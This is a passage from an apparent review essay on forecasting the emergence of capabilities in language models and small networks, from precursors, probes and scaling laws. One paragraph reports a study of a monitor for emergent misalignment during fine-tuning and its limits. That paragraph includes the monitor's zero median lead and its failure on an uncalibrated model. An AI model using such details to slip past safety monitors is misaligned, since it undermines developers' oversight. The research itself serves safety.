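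The parity result is even less convincing. The models read and write single characters, and the answer is either "ODD" or "EVEN", so the first letter determines the rest. A probe that guessed the first letter and got every other letter right would score about 86%, almost the same as the actual probe's 87%. The task also counts as learned at 50% accuracy, which guessing would achieve.

Copying and reversing are stronger evidence. With 81% accuracy on each of five independent tokens, about 35% of whole answers would be correct, but the model got none right. However, the smallest model learned to copy at step 700, and Billa saved a checkpoint every 100 steps in that period, so this comparison only shows that the information was there slightly before the model could use it.

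### Representations shrink, then expand

A probe has to be trained separately for every task. Billa also measured something that needs no labels, the number of dimensions a model effectively uses to represent a task's inputs. The method takes the last layer's activations on 200 examples and computes their singular values, which measure how much the activations spread out along each of a set of independent directions. Dividing each singular value by the total gives its share p. The effective dimension, called RankMe, is

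RankMe = exp(−Σ p ln p).

Four equal shares give a RankMe of 4. Shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give 1.4, because nearly all the variation is along one direction.

RankMe fell sharply during the first 200 to 1,000 steps in every task and at every model size, then recovered. It fell most in layers near the output. For example, in the 25-million-parameter model, RankMe on modular arithmetic fell to 14.8 in the first layer and 2.3 in the last. Billa suggests that the layers closest to the output adapt first because they receive the strongest training signal.

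RankMe fell by different amounts on different tasks. For modular arithmetic, its minimum in the last layer was about 2.0 at all sizes. Billa connects this with the circular method that Nanda and colleagues found in their network, since a point on a circle needs only two dimensions. That explanation seems doubtful, because the network Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies, and the minimum comes well before the models can do the task.

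Billa's main claim is that the fall in RankMe precedes the learning of hard tasks. At medium difficulty, it did so for addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication at all six sizes and with three seeds, 54 cases out of 54. However, Billa classified tasks as hard partly because models learned them late. If the fall is always over by step 1,000 and a hard task is one that takes thousands of steps, the fall will come first whatever the connection between them. A clock would do equally well. Among the hard tasks, the depth of the fall predicted the order of learning no better than chance. (Billa also tried other measures, including the local learning coefficient, or LLC, which gave no distinct signal beforehand.)

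To test the idea on a language model, Billa screened seven more benchmarks and chose one that Pythia-2.8B learned late, a logic puzzle about putting objects in order. The model scored 0% up to step 10,000, 24% at step 50,000 and 50% at the end of training. RankMe reached its minimum at step 32 and recovered by step 1,000, so Billa reports a lead of about 49,000 steps. But the smaller Pythia-410M went through nearly the same fall in RankMe, to 6.8 compared with 7.8 in the larger model. If the fall is treated as a forecast, this was a false positive, because Pythia-410M never properly learned the task. Its accuracy peaked at 28% and dropped to 4%.

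*Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues, 2026) gives a broader reason to doubt that such measurements can predict performance. It studies 108 small language models trained with different sizes, amounts of data and training settings. The main measurement was the effective rank of the readout, calculated from its weights with the same kind of formula. The best models often had a high rank, but so did many poor ones, and among models of one size with almost the same loss, the rank differed by a factor of two. Much of the variation came from settings such as batch size, the number of examples per training step. Loss on familiar text predicted performance on unfamiliar text better than the rank did.

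Kulkarni and colleagues compare finished models, so their study doesn't rule out that a change in geometry within one training run is informative. They recommend using these measures to diagnose training, and comparing them only between models with matching settings.

### A very weak signal

Some evidence that a model holds information before it can use it is close to the limit of what a probe can detect. Lam-Muir trained a 30-million-parameter recurrent-depth transformer, which applies the same block of four layers repeatedly before answering. The model had to follow chains of relations between the inhabitants of a small artificial world. A three-hop question gives a starting point and three relations to follow, and has 40 possible answers. One version of the model saw the questions as English-like sentences, and another saw them as symbols.

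An early signal would be valuable in cases like the verbal version, whose answers gave no hint of how quickly it would learn four-hop questions. It took 13,055 passes through the training material to master three-hop questions, and during that time it never got more than 3 of 40 four-hop questions right. When four-hop questions were added to training, it mastered them in eight passes.

Lam-Muir trained probes on the activations just before the answer, using questions that the model didn't yet answer correctly:

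| | Verbal version | Symbolic version |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 5.6% | 10.2% |
| Answer frequency | 4.8% | 4.6% |
| Untrained model | 2.5% | 4.6% |
| Uniform guessing | 2.5% | 2.5% |

In the verbal version, the probe was more than twice as accurate as uniform guessing, but less than one percentage point more accurate than guessing based on answer frequency. About 1% of 1,000 tests with shuffled labels did at least as well. The probe made correct predictions for only 16 of the 40 answers. The symbolic result is more convincing because none of the 1,000 shuffled tests reached 6.5% accuracy, but that probe was still wrong nine times out of ten, which is too often for a usable forecast.

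Lam-Muir concluded that repeating the measurement at successive checkpoints couldn't cleanly show whether the signal grew. The probe was tested only on questions the model still got wrong, so questions dropped out of the test as the model learned them. Suppose a probe can read 20% of the answers to 50 easy questions and 5% of the answers to 50 hard ones, for an overall accuracy of 12.5%. Once the model has learned the easy questions, only the hard ones remain, and the accuracy drops to 5% even though nothing about the activations has got worse.

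A fixed set of questions would have solved the problem, but only 55% of the questions still qualified from one checkpoint to the next, and none qualified throughout the three-hop stage. Lam-Muir therefore decided not to draw the curve. Studies that use probes to track a developing ability should choose the questions beforehand and keep them in the test after the model has learned them.

### Predicting one task from similar tasks

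In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for similarities between whole tasks rather than for the answer to each question. They tested what they call the Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis, the idea that models learn skills in a stable order, with simple skills before the combinations built from them. They made 53 simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running", and 38 that combine simple ones, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They then tested about 20 checkpoints of each model, with models ranging from 410 million to 13 billion parameters.

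The order in which skills appeared was fairly stable across models. Copying came first, followed by simple changes to text, then translation and world knowledge, with multi-step reasoning near the end. Liu and colleagues compared the orders using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. When they dated each skill from when a model reached 80% accuracy, the correlation averaged 0.81 over 45 pairs of models, with a low of 0.64. When they instead used a set fraction of the model's own best score, the average fell to about 0.5. Combined tasks usually appeared no earlier than their parts, but 22 of 76 appeared before at least one part.

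For the prediction, Liu and colleagues represented each task by a vector, usually the average activation at one layer just before the model answers. They measured the similarity of two tasks i and j as

K = exp(−‖v_i − v_j‖² / 2σ²),

which is 1 when the vectors are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. The constant σ sets how quickly the similarity falls. They left out one combined task at a time and predicted its accuracy at every checkpoint as a weighted combination of the other tasks' accuracies, with weights that depend on these similarities.

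They did this for 26 combined tasks and scored the predictions by R², the squared correlation between the predicted and actual curves, and by error, the average distance between the curves on a scale from 0 to 1. For comparison, they repeated the prediction using only the simple tasks.

| Model | R², all other tasks | Error, all other tasks | R², simple tasks only | Error, simple tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
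| Pythia-410M | 0.68 | 0.195 | 0.72 | 0.301 |
| OLMo2-1B | 0.72 | 0.070 | 0.60 | 0.289 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.78 | 0.086 | 0.76 | 0.193 |
| Amber (7B) | 0.75 | 0.082 | 0.73 | 0.205 |
| Crystal (7B) | 0.68 | 0.133 | 0.57 | 0.315 |
| OLMo2-7B | 0.77 | 0.068 | 0.69 | 0.208 |
| OLMo3-7B | 0.69 | 0.079 | 0.49 | 0.215 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.81 | 0.136 | 0.79 | 0.194 |
| OLMo2-13B | 0.84 | 0.099 | 0.86 | 0.242 |

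An error of 0.07 is good. For OLMo2-7B, the predicted curve for translating French into capitalised English was off by only 0.017 on average. The error is more informative than R², because a curve with the right shape but the wrong height can still have a high R². For OLMo2-13B, predicting from simple tasks alone raised R² slightly but more than doubled the error. Combined tasks evidently share a difficulty that the simple tasks within them lack, so other combined tasks are needed to predict them well.

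The method predicts a task's accuracy curve without measuring it, but it doesn't forecast the future, because predicting accuracy at a given checkpoint requires the other tasks' accuracies at that same checkpoint. It also builds each task's vector only from prompts that the model answers correctly, so there is no vector for a task the model can't yet do at all. Liu and colleagues discarded tasks whose curves were almost flat, mostly word-reversal tasks whose accuracy stayed near zero. This removed the cases in which the method could have wrongly predicted an ability that never appeared.

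The comparison with simple tasks also doesn't establish how much the activations contribute. Most learning curves start low and rise, so the plain average of the other combined tasks' curves might come close to the curve being predicted. If skills appear in much the same order in different models, as the paper's results suggest, an earlier model's curve may also be a good guide to the next model's, with no need to look inside either model.

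## Can the timing of a new capability be forecast during training?

Since 2023, several groups have proposed warning signs in the loss, weights or activations that a new capability is about to appear during training. Most of their studies show that a signal usually changes before the capability appears. Fewer test whether the signal gives a usable forecast, with a predicted time, a margin of error and a count of false alarms.

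### Signs in the loss curve and in expert routing

Many of the early attempts concern grokking, in which a network generalises long after it has memorised its training examples. Grokking happens only with some training settings, and finding out which can take many thousands of steps. Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, proposed looking at the first 400 steps. They had noticed that the training loss tends to oscillate early on in networks that later grok, so they removed the slow trend from the early loss curve and measured the variance of the rest. They mapped this variance over a grid of learning rates and weight decays, and the map looked similar to one of accuracy on new examples after 10,000 steps.

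At best, this indicates whether a network will grok, but not when. A resemblance between two maps also provides no threshold for raising an alarm and no count of false alarms. Some false alarms are likely, because Notsawo and colleagues found that a high learning rate increases the oscillations without necessarily leading to grokking.

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, studied OLMoE, a full-size language model with 7 billion parameters. In this mixture-of-experts model, layers contain many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. A text's pathway is the set of experts it passes through, layer by layer. Li and colleagues measured how much the pathways of different texts differed at ten checkpoints. The pathways of a group of training texts continued to become more alike after the loss on those texts had levelled off.

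This measure followed benchmark accuracy far more closely than the loss did. On mathematics, its correlation with accuracy was −0.95, compared with −0.04 for the training loss. But Li and colleagues calculated the correlations only from checkpoints after accuracy had begun its sustained rise, and compared the two quantities at the same checkpoint, so they were tracking a capability rather than forecasting it. They also had at most ten checkpoints, and because accuracy was rising, anything that moved steadily in one direction would have correlated well with it, including the number of training steps. The measure could still save money, because an unfinished model has to be fine-tuned before it can be tested on benchmarks.

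### Forecasts from the training settings

Some forecasts don't require any measurements from the run. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small language models with different batch sizes B (the number of texts per update) and context sizes C (the number of tokens per text). They dated the formation of induction heads from the point where some head's attention to the right earlier token began to climb. The number of updates this took was approximately

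U = 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62).

With 16 texts of 1,024 tokens per update, the equation gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. With 128 texts, it gives about 1,300 updates, or 170 million tokens. Induction heads therefore form after fewer updates but more tokens when batches are larger. Model size made no significant difference.

The correlation between predicted and observed token counts was 0.986 for models of up to 7 billion parameters. However, Aoyama and colleagues calculated it on the same runs they had used to fit the equation, and predictions with a high correlation over such a wide range can still have fairly large errors in individual cases. For Pythia, which was trained on batches of 1,024 texts of 2,048 tokens each, the equation predicts that induction would appear after about 820 million tokens, but later measurements found almost none at 1.07 billion.

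They also studied whether induction heads form at all. They trained 60 models on artificial text while controlling how often a token recurred (its frequency) and how often the same token then followed it again (its reliability). The boundary between success and failure was roughly

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378).

For the heads to form, the repetition has to be about 89% reliable if only 1% of positions contain a recurring token, but 20% is enough if half of them do. These experiments did include many runs in which the heads never formed, although the boundary again comes from the same 60 models it describes.

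An equation based on settings gives the same date for every seed. This may not matter much for induction heads, which appeared at similar times in the three seeds that Aoyama and colleagues compared. It matters more for the abilities that Baherwani and colleagues studied, whose timing varied greatly between seeds.

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, add one internal measurement to the settings. Let V be the sum of the squares of all the weights. Once a network has memorised its examples, weight decay shrinks V exponentially, and the network generalises around the time V reaches a threshold V*. The delay is therefore

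delay = ln(V_mem / V*) / (2κηλ),

where V_mem is the value at memorisation, η is the learning rate, λ is the strength of weight decay, and κ is a correction for the training algorithm. For a one-layer transformer, κ is about 0.24. If η = 0.001, λ = 1 and V has to fall to a third of its value, the delay is about 2,300 steps. Halving the weight decay doubles it.

This was a proper forecast, as Truong and colleagues estimated κ and V* from one combination of settings and then predicted the delay in 26 other runs. The delay varied by a factor of 41 across those runs, and the average error was 17.7%. Repeated runs with identical settings differ by about 20%, so the forecast could not improve much without predicting differences between seeds. The internal measurement may contribute less than it seems to, because the ratio of V* to V_mem is fairly stable within an architecture. Most of the variation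 in the forecast therefore comes from the learning rate and weight decay, which are known in advance. Using the formula on a new architecture requires measuring κ again, since it ranged from about 0.18 to 0.37 across four architectures.

### Spectral and curvature signals

Spectral signals, such as the effective dimension that Billa measured, summarise how a network's weights or activations spread across different directions. In *From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* (2026), Hennick and Corlouer derive a spectral signal that resembles heat capacity in physics and apply it to four kinds of abrupt change in training. According to *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026), Hennick and Corlouer report no lead time, margin of error or false-alarm rate, so the signal's usefulness as a warning is unknown.

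In *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), the group behind the grokking formula, tracked how evenly the activations' variance is spread across directions. Their measure, H, is the entropy in Billa's RankMe formula, calculated from the variance and divided by its maximum. It is 1 when the variance is spread evenly and 0 when it all lies along one direction. In all ten of their runs on modular arithmetic, H fell below 0.609 before the network generalised, by 1,020 steps on average. They also fitted a curve that converts the current value of H into the time remaining. Its forecasts came 12,370 steps ahead on average, with an average error of 4.1%.

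The forecast is less precise than that small error suggests. Its 95% interval was plus or minus 6,000 steps, about half the lead, and the curve explained only 54% of the variation in the time remaining. The threshold also changed with the task, rising to 0.655 for combining permutations. More seriously, H collapsed in simpler, attention-free networks that never grokked, so an alarm based on H alone would have given false alarms in those runs.

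Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, tracks the curvature of the loss surface. From the current weights, Xu takes one training step on batch A and then one on batch B, then returns to those weights and trains on the same batches in the opposite order. Curvature makes the two endpoints differ, so Xu measures the distance between them, scaled by the size of the steps. The method raises an alarm when this scaled distance exceeds both ten times its starting level and a fixed minimum.

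In all 12 runs that grokked, the alarm came 600 to 1,600 steps before test accuracy reached 90%, which typically happened between steps 1,900 and 3,400. But Xu also trained networks on two harder formulas that they never learned to generalise, and the signal still rose to 30 to 50 times its starting level. It rose at least 500-fold in the runs that grokked, so the two groups are easy to separate afterwards, but their curves overlapped early in training, when a forecast would be useful.

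A long lead can also make the predicted date less certain. At the lowest learning rate, networks took about 136,000 steps to grok, and the signal appeared within the first 5% of that time. If a signal appears at step 6,800 and that is 4% of the way, the network will grok at step 170,000, but if it is 6% of the way, the network will grok at about step 113,000. At high learning rates, the signal gives little warning because it appears at almost the same time as the new ability.

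Xu's follow-up, *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026), repeated the measurements on two other tasks: translating simple commands into actions and tracking how deeply brackets are nested. The curvature signal gave advance warning in 11 of the 12 command runs that grokked and in all 15 bracket runs. A second signal, based on how much of the weights' movement is along one direction, changed before grokking on brackets and arithmetic. Those results alone would have been good reason to trust it, but on commands it changed only after grokking.

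### Forecasting induction, seed by seed

Howe set out to test warning signs by the standards of forecasting. The main experiment uses the previous-token head as the warning sign for induction, because the induction head depends on it.

Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers with identical settings and different seeds. They learned an artificial language in which each token depends on the one before it. Passages recur at varying distances, since in a first version the models could have copied by always looking back a fixed number of positions. Howe also trained 15 models that couldn't acquire induction. Ten saw the same language without the repeated passages, and five had only one layer.

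The event and the alarm both had fixed definitions:

- The event was the point where the model's advantage in predicting repeated text reached 2 units of loss, which makes the right token about 7.4 times as probable. It had to stay there for two evaluations in a row.
- The alarm was the point where any first-layer head reached a score of 0.10 for attending to the previous token.

An earlier definition, half of each run's own maximum, had failed because a single extreme value late in training could move the event.

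Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarms went off in almost the same order as the events, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The median lead was 975 steps, about 15% of the time induction took to appear, and leads varied only between 825 and 1,125 steps.

Howe then tested the training loss as a predictor, using the threshold that worked best in hindsight. It also reached a correlation of 0.977, but its median lead was 50 steps, and in at least one run it was 25 steps late. The loss was falling because induction was already forming. A correlation alone can't distinguish a forecast from quick detection of a change already under way, so Howe recommends always reporting the lead with it. Early signs of copying in the model's behaviour didn't predict the timing, with a correlation of −0.03.

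To attach a margin of error, Howe used the first 15 seeds to see how far the forecasts missed, and set an interval wide enough to include about 90% of such misses. The interval was 300 steps wide:

event = alarm + 825 to alarm + 1,125.

An alarm at step 5,000 therefore gives a forecast that the capability will appear between steps 5,825 and 6,125. An equation based only on settings would predict the same step for all 30 models, though the actual steps spanned a range of 1,750. The internal signal narrows this range to 300 steps, but only after more than 80% of the training that precedes the capability.

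Howe froze this rule, published it in a code repository, and only then trained new models under different conditions:

| Test | What changed | Events inside the interval | Median lead (steps) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining seeds | Nothing | 15 of 15 | 975 | 0 of 15 |
| First blind test | Wider model, less repetition | 10 of 10 | 1,012 | 0 of 3 |
| Second blind test | A different artificial language | 9 of 10 | 988 | 0 of 3 |

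(The lead and false alarms in the first row are for the whole original set of models.)

These are good results for a rule that could no longer be adjusted. The blind tests are small, though, and three blocked runs are too few to estimate the false alarm rate well. An alarm that went off falsely in half of such runs would still have a one-in-eight chance of passing all three.

Howe also checked whether the precursor came before the capability in models that other people had trained. In Pythia, the previous-token score was already 0.37 at 1.07 billion tokens, when the induction score was 0.019. Both were high by the next checkpoint examined, at 2.1 billion. OLMo-2 showed the same order. But the Pythia models Howe examined all acquired induction at the same token count, so they can't show whether the alarm predicts differences in timing between runs.

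### Why the fixed rule broke

The fixed rule assumes that induction always follows the alarm by about 975 steps. Howe tested this by changing the speed of learning. Halving the learning rate made the gap 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. With either change, induction would come about 2,200 or 2,300 steps after the alarm, more than a thousand steps after the end of the forecast interval.

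The likely reason is that the amount of learning per step varies. With a lower learning rate, each update changes the weights less, so both heads need more updates to form and the gap between them grows. A smaller batch gives each update less text to learn from. The first two blind tests had changed the model and the language but kept the pace of learning about the same, so they couldn't reveal the problem.

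When Howe compared the alarm with the whole time to the event, the proportion was much more stable. Across 80 runs, the alarm came at a median of 84.3% of the way, with a range of 73.9% to 89.8%. This suggests a proportional rule:

event ≈ 1.19 × alarm.

If the alarm comes at step 5,000, the proportional forecast is about step 5,950, close to the middle of the fixed rule's interval. If slower training delays the alarm to step 12,000, the proportional forecast is about step 14,280, while the fixed rule still adds only 825 to 1,125 steps.

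Howe had found this rule by looking at finished runs, so it needed its own blind test. The frozen interval ran from 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step, and the results for all five models trained at a new learning rate fell inside it. For an alarm at step 5,000, this interval spans 1,250 steps (5,550 to 6,800), compared with 300 for the first interval. The five results ranged only from 1.16 to 1.23 times the alarm step, so a narrower interval may be possible. Howe has no established explanation for the proportion, and it may differ for other architectures or capabilities.

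### A language designed to cause false alarms

The original blocked models raised no false alarms because the previous-token head never formed. Howe had predicted that it would form even without repetition. But each token in that language depended only on the one before it, so the model could predict the next token from the current one, and looking at earlier tokens didn't help.

Howe therefore built a "trap" language in which the token before the current one determines which of two sets of probabilities applies to the next token. In this language, a previous-token head reduces the loss whether or not the model can learn induction.

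The alarm went off in all 10 blocked runs, between steps 650 and 4,400. The precursor was present each time, but it had formed for a different purpose. Precursors generally have this problem because a component that one capability needs may also be useful for something else. Finding the component shows that one requirement is met, but not that the others are.

The fix, which Howe specified before running the test, was to require that the previous-token head and the first signs of copying in the model's behaviour both appear at the same evaluation. This combination raised no false alarms in the 10 blocked runs. In the 10 runs that did learn induction, it put the events in exactly the right order, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. The behavioural signal alone went off too early in two of those 10 runs.

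The repaired forecast now needs a behavioural test as well as the model's internals. The test must detect the new ability while it is still weak, and developers may not have one for an ability they haven't anticipated. Howe reports no false alarms in a total of 33 blocked runs when the signals suited the language. With 33 runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%.

### Signals and thresholds that failed

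Howe had developed these methods on 466 grokking runs, where more of the attempts failed. The runs covered modular arithmetic and handwritten digit recognition. Some included interventions that changed the time of grokking by a factor of up to 100.

Of the methods that failed, the most promising was a spectral probe that needed no labelled examples. In validation, it gave 34,200 steps of warning before grokking. Howe then tested it on new runs, with the criteria fixed in advance, and it raised false alarms in networks that could not generalise. The probe was mostly detecting which runs had received an intervention. It had appeared to predict the timing of grokking because the interventions also changed that timing.

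On the arithmetic tasks, no forecaster could keep false alarms to 5%. Some networks blocked from generalising had built most of the right structure, and looked closer to success than the successful networks did shortly before they generalised. Thresholds set on arithmetic also failed on digit recognition, and vice versa.

A third failure came from fitting an alarm too closely to its training runs. Howe combined several internal measurements, including the overall size of the weights, into a forecaster for digit recognition. It gave a median lead of 10,400 steps, about 60% of the delay, without false alarms in blocked networks. But when Howe fitted it to ordinary runs and tested it on runs with interventions, it no longer gave a useful lead. The size of the weights had helped to rule out false alarms, and the interventions held the weights at sizes where ordinary networks never generalise.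 A simpler probe of what the network had learned still gave thousands of steps of warning, but was more prone to false alarms.

Howe's best compromise combined such a probe with a range of weight sizes in which grokking is possible. The range came from earlier work on the mechanism and was not fitted to the runs. The combination still gave 12,400 steps of warning under the same interventions. This is some evidence that knowing the mechanism helps an alarm keep working when training changes, whereas fitting more data from the old conditions does not.

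Thresholds are a problem in larger models too. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) monitored four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters for emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow fine-tuning on data with a narrow flaw. Every ten training steps, they measured how far the activations had moved along seven directions for traits such as honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. They used these movements to estimate the share of misaligned answers, and raised an alarm when the estimate exceeded 6%.

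On datasets that they had not used for calibration, the monitor missed only 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the safe ones. A monitor using the training loss missed 47%. But in the 24 runs that became dangerous, the alarm came before the misbehaviour crossed the threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four. The median lead was zero. This is excellent detection, and it could tell developers when to run more expensive tests, but it gives them little time to prevent anything. (All five wrongly flagged checkpoints came from runs that later became dangerous, so they were arguably early warnings.)

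When Nghiem and colleagues applied the same kind of monitor to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model without recalibrating it, it missed every dangerous checkpoint. With calibration data from that model, it missed 16.4% of them. Recalibration requires runs in which the misbehaviour has already happened, so the monitor can't be recalibrated for a new model before that model's first dangerous run.

### What a developer would need

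Howe's forecasts work for one capability with a known mechanism, in two-layer models trained on artificial languages. The seeds did not differ much. The slowest model took 1.31 times as long as the fastest, just above the minimum of 1.3 that Howe had set for the experiment to count. Howe also preregistered the experiment in a personal repository, with no outside body to check it.

For most capabilities that worry AI developers, nobody knows what the precursor would be. A benchmark like Howe's can only test precursors that researchers have already proposed. An alarm based on a precursor also has to be designed for a specific capability, so it would give no warning of one that nobody thought to look for.

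A company usually trains its largest model only once, so it has no set of seeds to calibrate an interval and no blocked runs to count false alarms. Howe suggests training models without the data or architecture that a capability needs, including some in which the precursor is useful for another purpose. These models would probably have to be smaller, so the company would be relying on the alarm to transfer to the large one, and thresholds have often failed to transfer even between small networks.

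## Can anyone forecast what a larger model will be able to do?

Developers most want a forecast before they train a larger model, when it has no internals to examine. At that point they have only smaller models, the plans for the new one and other people's results. The established methods use only losses and test scores, so a forecast based on internals has to improve on those methods.

### From loss to ability

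The loss is the easiest thing to forecast. It usually falls smoothly as a model's number of parameters p and its number of training tokens d increase, along a curve called a scaling law:

loss = c + A/p^a + B/d^b.

Researchers fit the constants on small models and extend the curve to large ones. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found that such a law holds even for models of 4 million parameters, but only after a thorough search for good training settings. They could see no law when they tried four combinations of settings at each model size, and they needed 256 for an accurate one. They also warn that small errors compound when the curve is extended.

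Forecasting abilities from the loss is much less reliable. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18. On the others, scores jumped, fell, changed direction or showed no clear trend. The pattern also depended on details of the experiment. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, changed direction in one study but followed a clean trend in another, which used a different number of answer choices.

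### Using fine-tuning to see an ability early

The hardest case is an ability that no existing model has, because if every model scores at chance there is no trend to extend. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way to create one. When they fine-tuned models on a task, the ability appeared in weaker models than it otherwise would, and more fine-tuning data moved it to weaker models still. Their forecast works backwards from this effect:

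1. Take checkpoints of a small model that all score near chance when given only a few examples in the prompt.
2. Fine-tune each checkpoint on different amounts of task data, D, and test it.
3. Fit a line with a bend in it, score = B + A × max(E − L, 0), where L is the checkpoint's pre-training loss. The score stays flat until the loss falls below E, the point of emergence.
4. Model how that point moves with the amount of data, using E = k(log D)^α + C.
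5. Extend this curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. The result is the loss at which a model should gain the ability without fine-tuning.

Snell and colleagues fitted the curves on a 3-billion-parameter model from the open OpenLLaMA family and checked them against models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four tasks, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true one. They then removed the later checkpoints to see how early the forecast would have worked:

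| Task | Reach of the forecast (multiple of compute) |
|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 |

A reach of 4.3 means that the first model with the ability was trained with 4.3 times as much compute as the best model used for the forecast. On GSM8K, one forecast failed, although the forecasts on either side of it succeeded. All four abilities appeared in the larger models, so the experiment can't show how often the method would forecast an ability that never appears.

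Snell and colleagues also made a forecast that they couldn't check. Meta's Llama 2 models, with up to 70 billion parameters, solved almost none of the programming problems in a benchmark called APPS. They predicted that the ability would emerge at about 325 billion parameters, with a 90% interval from roughly 250 to 500 billion. The loss at that point would be only 0.15 lower than the 70-billion-parameter model's. An error of 0.1 in loss, which counted as a success in the earlier tests, would therefore change the predicted model size a lot.

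### Predicting one test from other tests

Another method from 2024 uses existing models. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto collected the scores of 77 open models on eight common benchmarks. The scores were so closely correlated that three weighted combinations of them accounted for about 97% of the variation. The first combination, a measure of general ability, accounted for nearly 80% alone.

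Within a family of models, this general ability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. Families differ in how much ability they get from the same compute. Ruan and colleagues therefore predicted each new task from the three combinations and not from compute, using an S-shaped curve. They fitted the curves on weaker models and tested them on stronger ones. The typical errors below, in percentage points, are the square roots of their mean squared errors:

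| Task previously described as emergent | Error using compute | Error using other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 | 6 |
| Questions in Persian | 14 | 6 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 25 | 11 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 35 | 10 |

The fitted curve for subtraction shows why the ability had seemed to appear suddenly. It rises from 9% to 89% while compute, measured on the scale of the Llama 2 family, grows about sixfold. A study with five models spread over several orders of magnitude of compute would probably have none in that range.

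Ruan and colleagues published their curves in May 2024, and the forecasts held up well when they checked them that September on 20 newer models, including one with 405 billion parameters. But to predict a model's score on one test, the method needs its scores on others, which aren't available before the model exists. Developers can estimate those scores from compute if the new model belongs to a known family, but the estimates add another source of error. The method is more useful for predicting results on tests that are expensive to run. For example, it predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from weaker models and simple benchmarks.

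### The most accurate recent forecasts

Researchers at Apple have since shown that compute alone can work well when one team controls the whole experiment. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models with up to 17 billion parameters on the same mixture of data, with 20 tokens per parameter. They described accuracy Q, adjusted for guessing, as a function of compute C:

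−log Q = A/C^α.

For instance, if the left side halves with every tenfold increase in compute, accuracy would rise from 10% to 32%, then 56%, then 75%. Krajewski and colleagues fitted the two constants for each of 12 benchmarks and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute. The average error was 2.0 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6, on GSM8K.

That is a hard standard to beat, but it applies only to abilities that have already begun to appear, because the fit excluded every run that scored less than five points above chance. The same limit applies to a better-known forecast, in which OpenAI predicted part of GPT-4's programming performance from models trained with a thousandth of the compute.

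In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) looked for a signal that is informative earlier. They gave a model an expert's written solution and recorded measurements such as how it ranked each of the expert's tokens and how confident it was. A model that can't solve a problem may still assign high probability to the right steps when it reads them. These measurements come from the model's output probabilities, so they require no understanding of its internals.

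In one training run of a 7-billion-parameter model, Patel and colleagues used the first 80,000 steps to forecast accuracy at step 1.4 million, about 18 times as far into training. Their average error over ten benchmarks was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for a forecast from loss and 5.5 for one from compute. However, their method was the most accurate on only five of the ten benchmarks. It is still unknown whether the same curves hold from one model size to another.

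They did have some success across sizes with an easier question. They used models of 4 to 90 million parameters to predict which of two training datasets would produce the better model with 1 billion parameters. With about a hundred-thousandth of the larger model's compute, they were right for more than 85% of the pairs drawn from 25 datasets.

### Same size, different outcomes

All these methods forecast one score for each model, which makes sense only if training runs of the same size perform similarly. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that such runs often perform differently. In one experiment, they trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, with 200 random seeds at each model size. At many sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that had learned a general method and one that had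 not.

The same split appeared on a grammar task. The models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both the correct English rule and a simpler, wrong one. With three layers, most of the 80 runs scored around 70%. With six layers, most scored 100% and some scored 0%, because each run had learned one of the two rules.

An average hides this split. Suppose that a failed run scores 5% and a successful one scores 90%, and that larger models succeed more often:

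| Runs that succeed | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 5% |
| 30% | 31% | 5% |
| 45% | 43% | 5% |
| 55% | 52% | 90% |
| 70% | 65% | 90% |
| 90% | 82% | 90% |

Average performance across random seeds rises smoothly with model size, but a researcher who trains one model at each size will probably see a sudden jump, at a size that depends partly on chance. Zhao and colleagues could get both smooth and abrupt curves from the same experiment by choosing different seeds. The split remained when they measured loss instead of accuracy, so all-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain it.

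In the third row of the table, a forecast of 43% would match the average but be wrong about every run. A useful forecast would give the probability that a run succeeds (45%) and the score to expect if it does (90%). Judging whether such forecasts are good takes many forecasts, not one run. For example, if 20 capabilities are each given a 30% chance of appearing, about six should appear.

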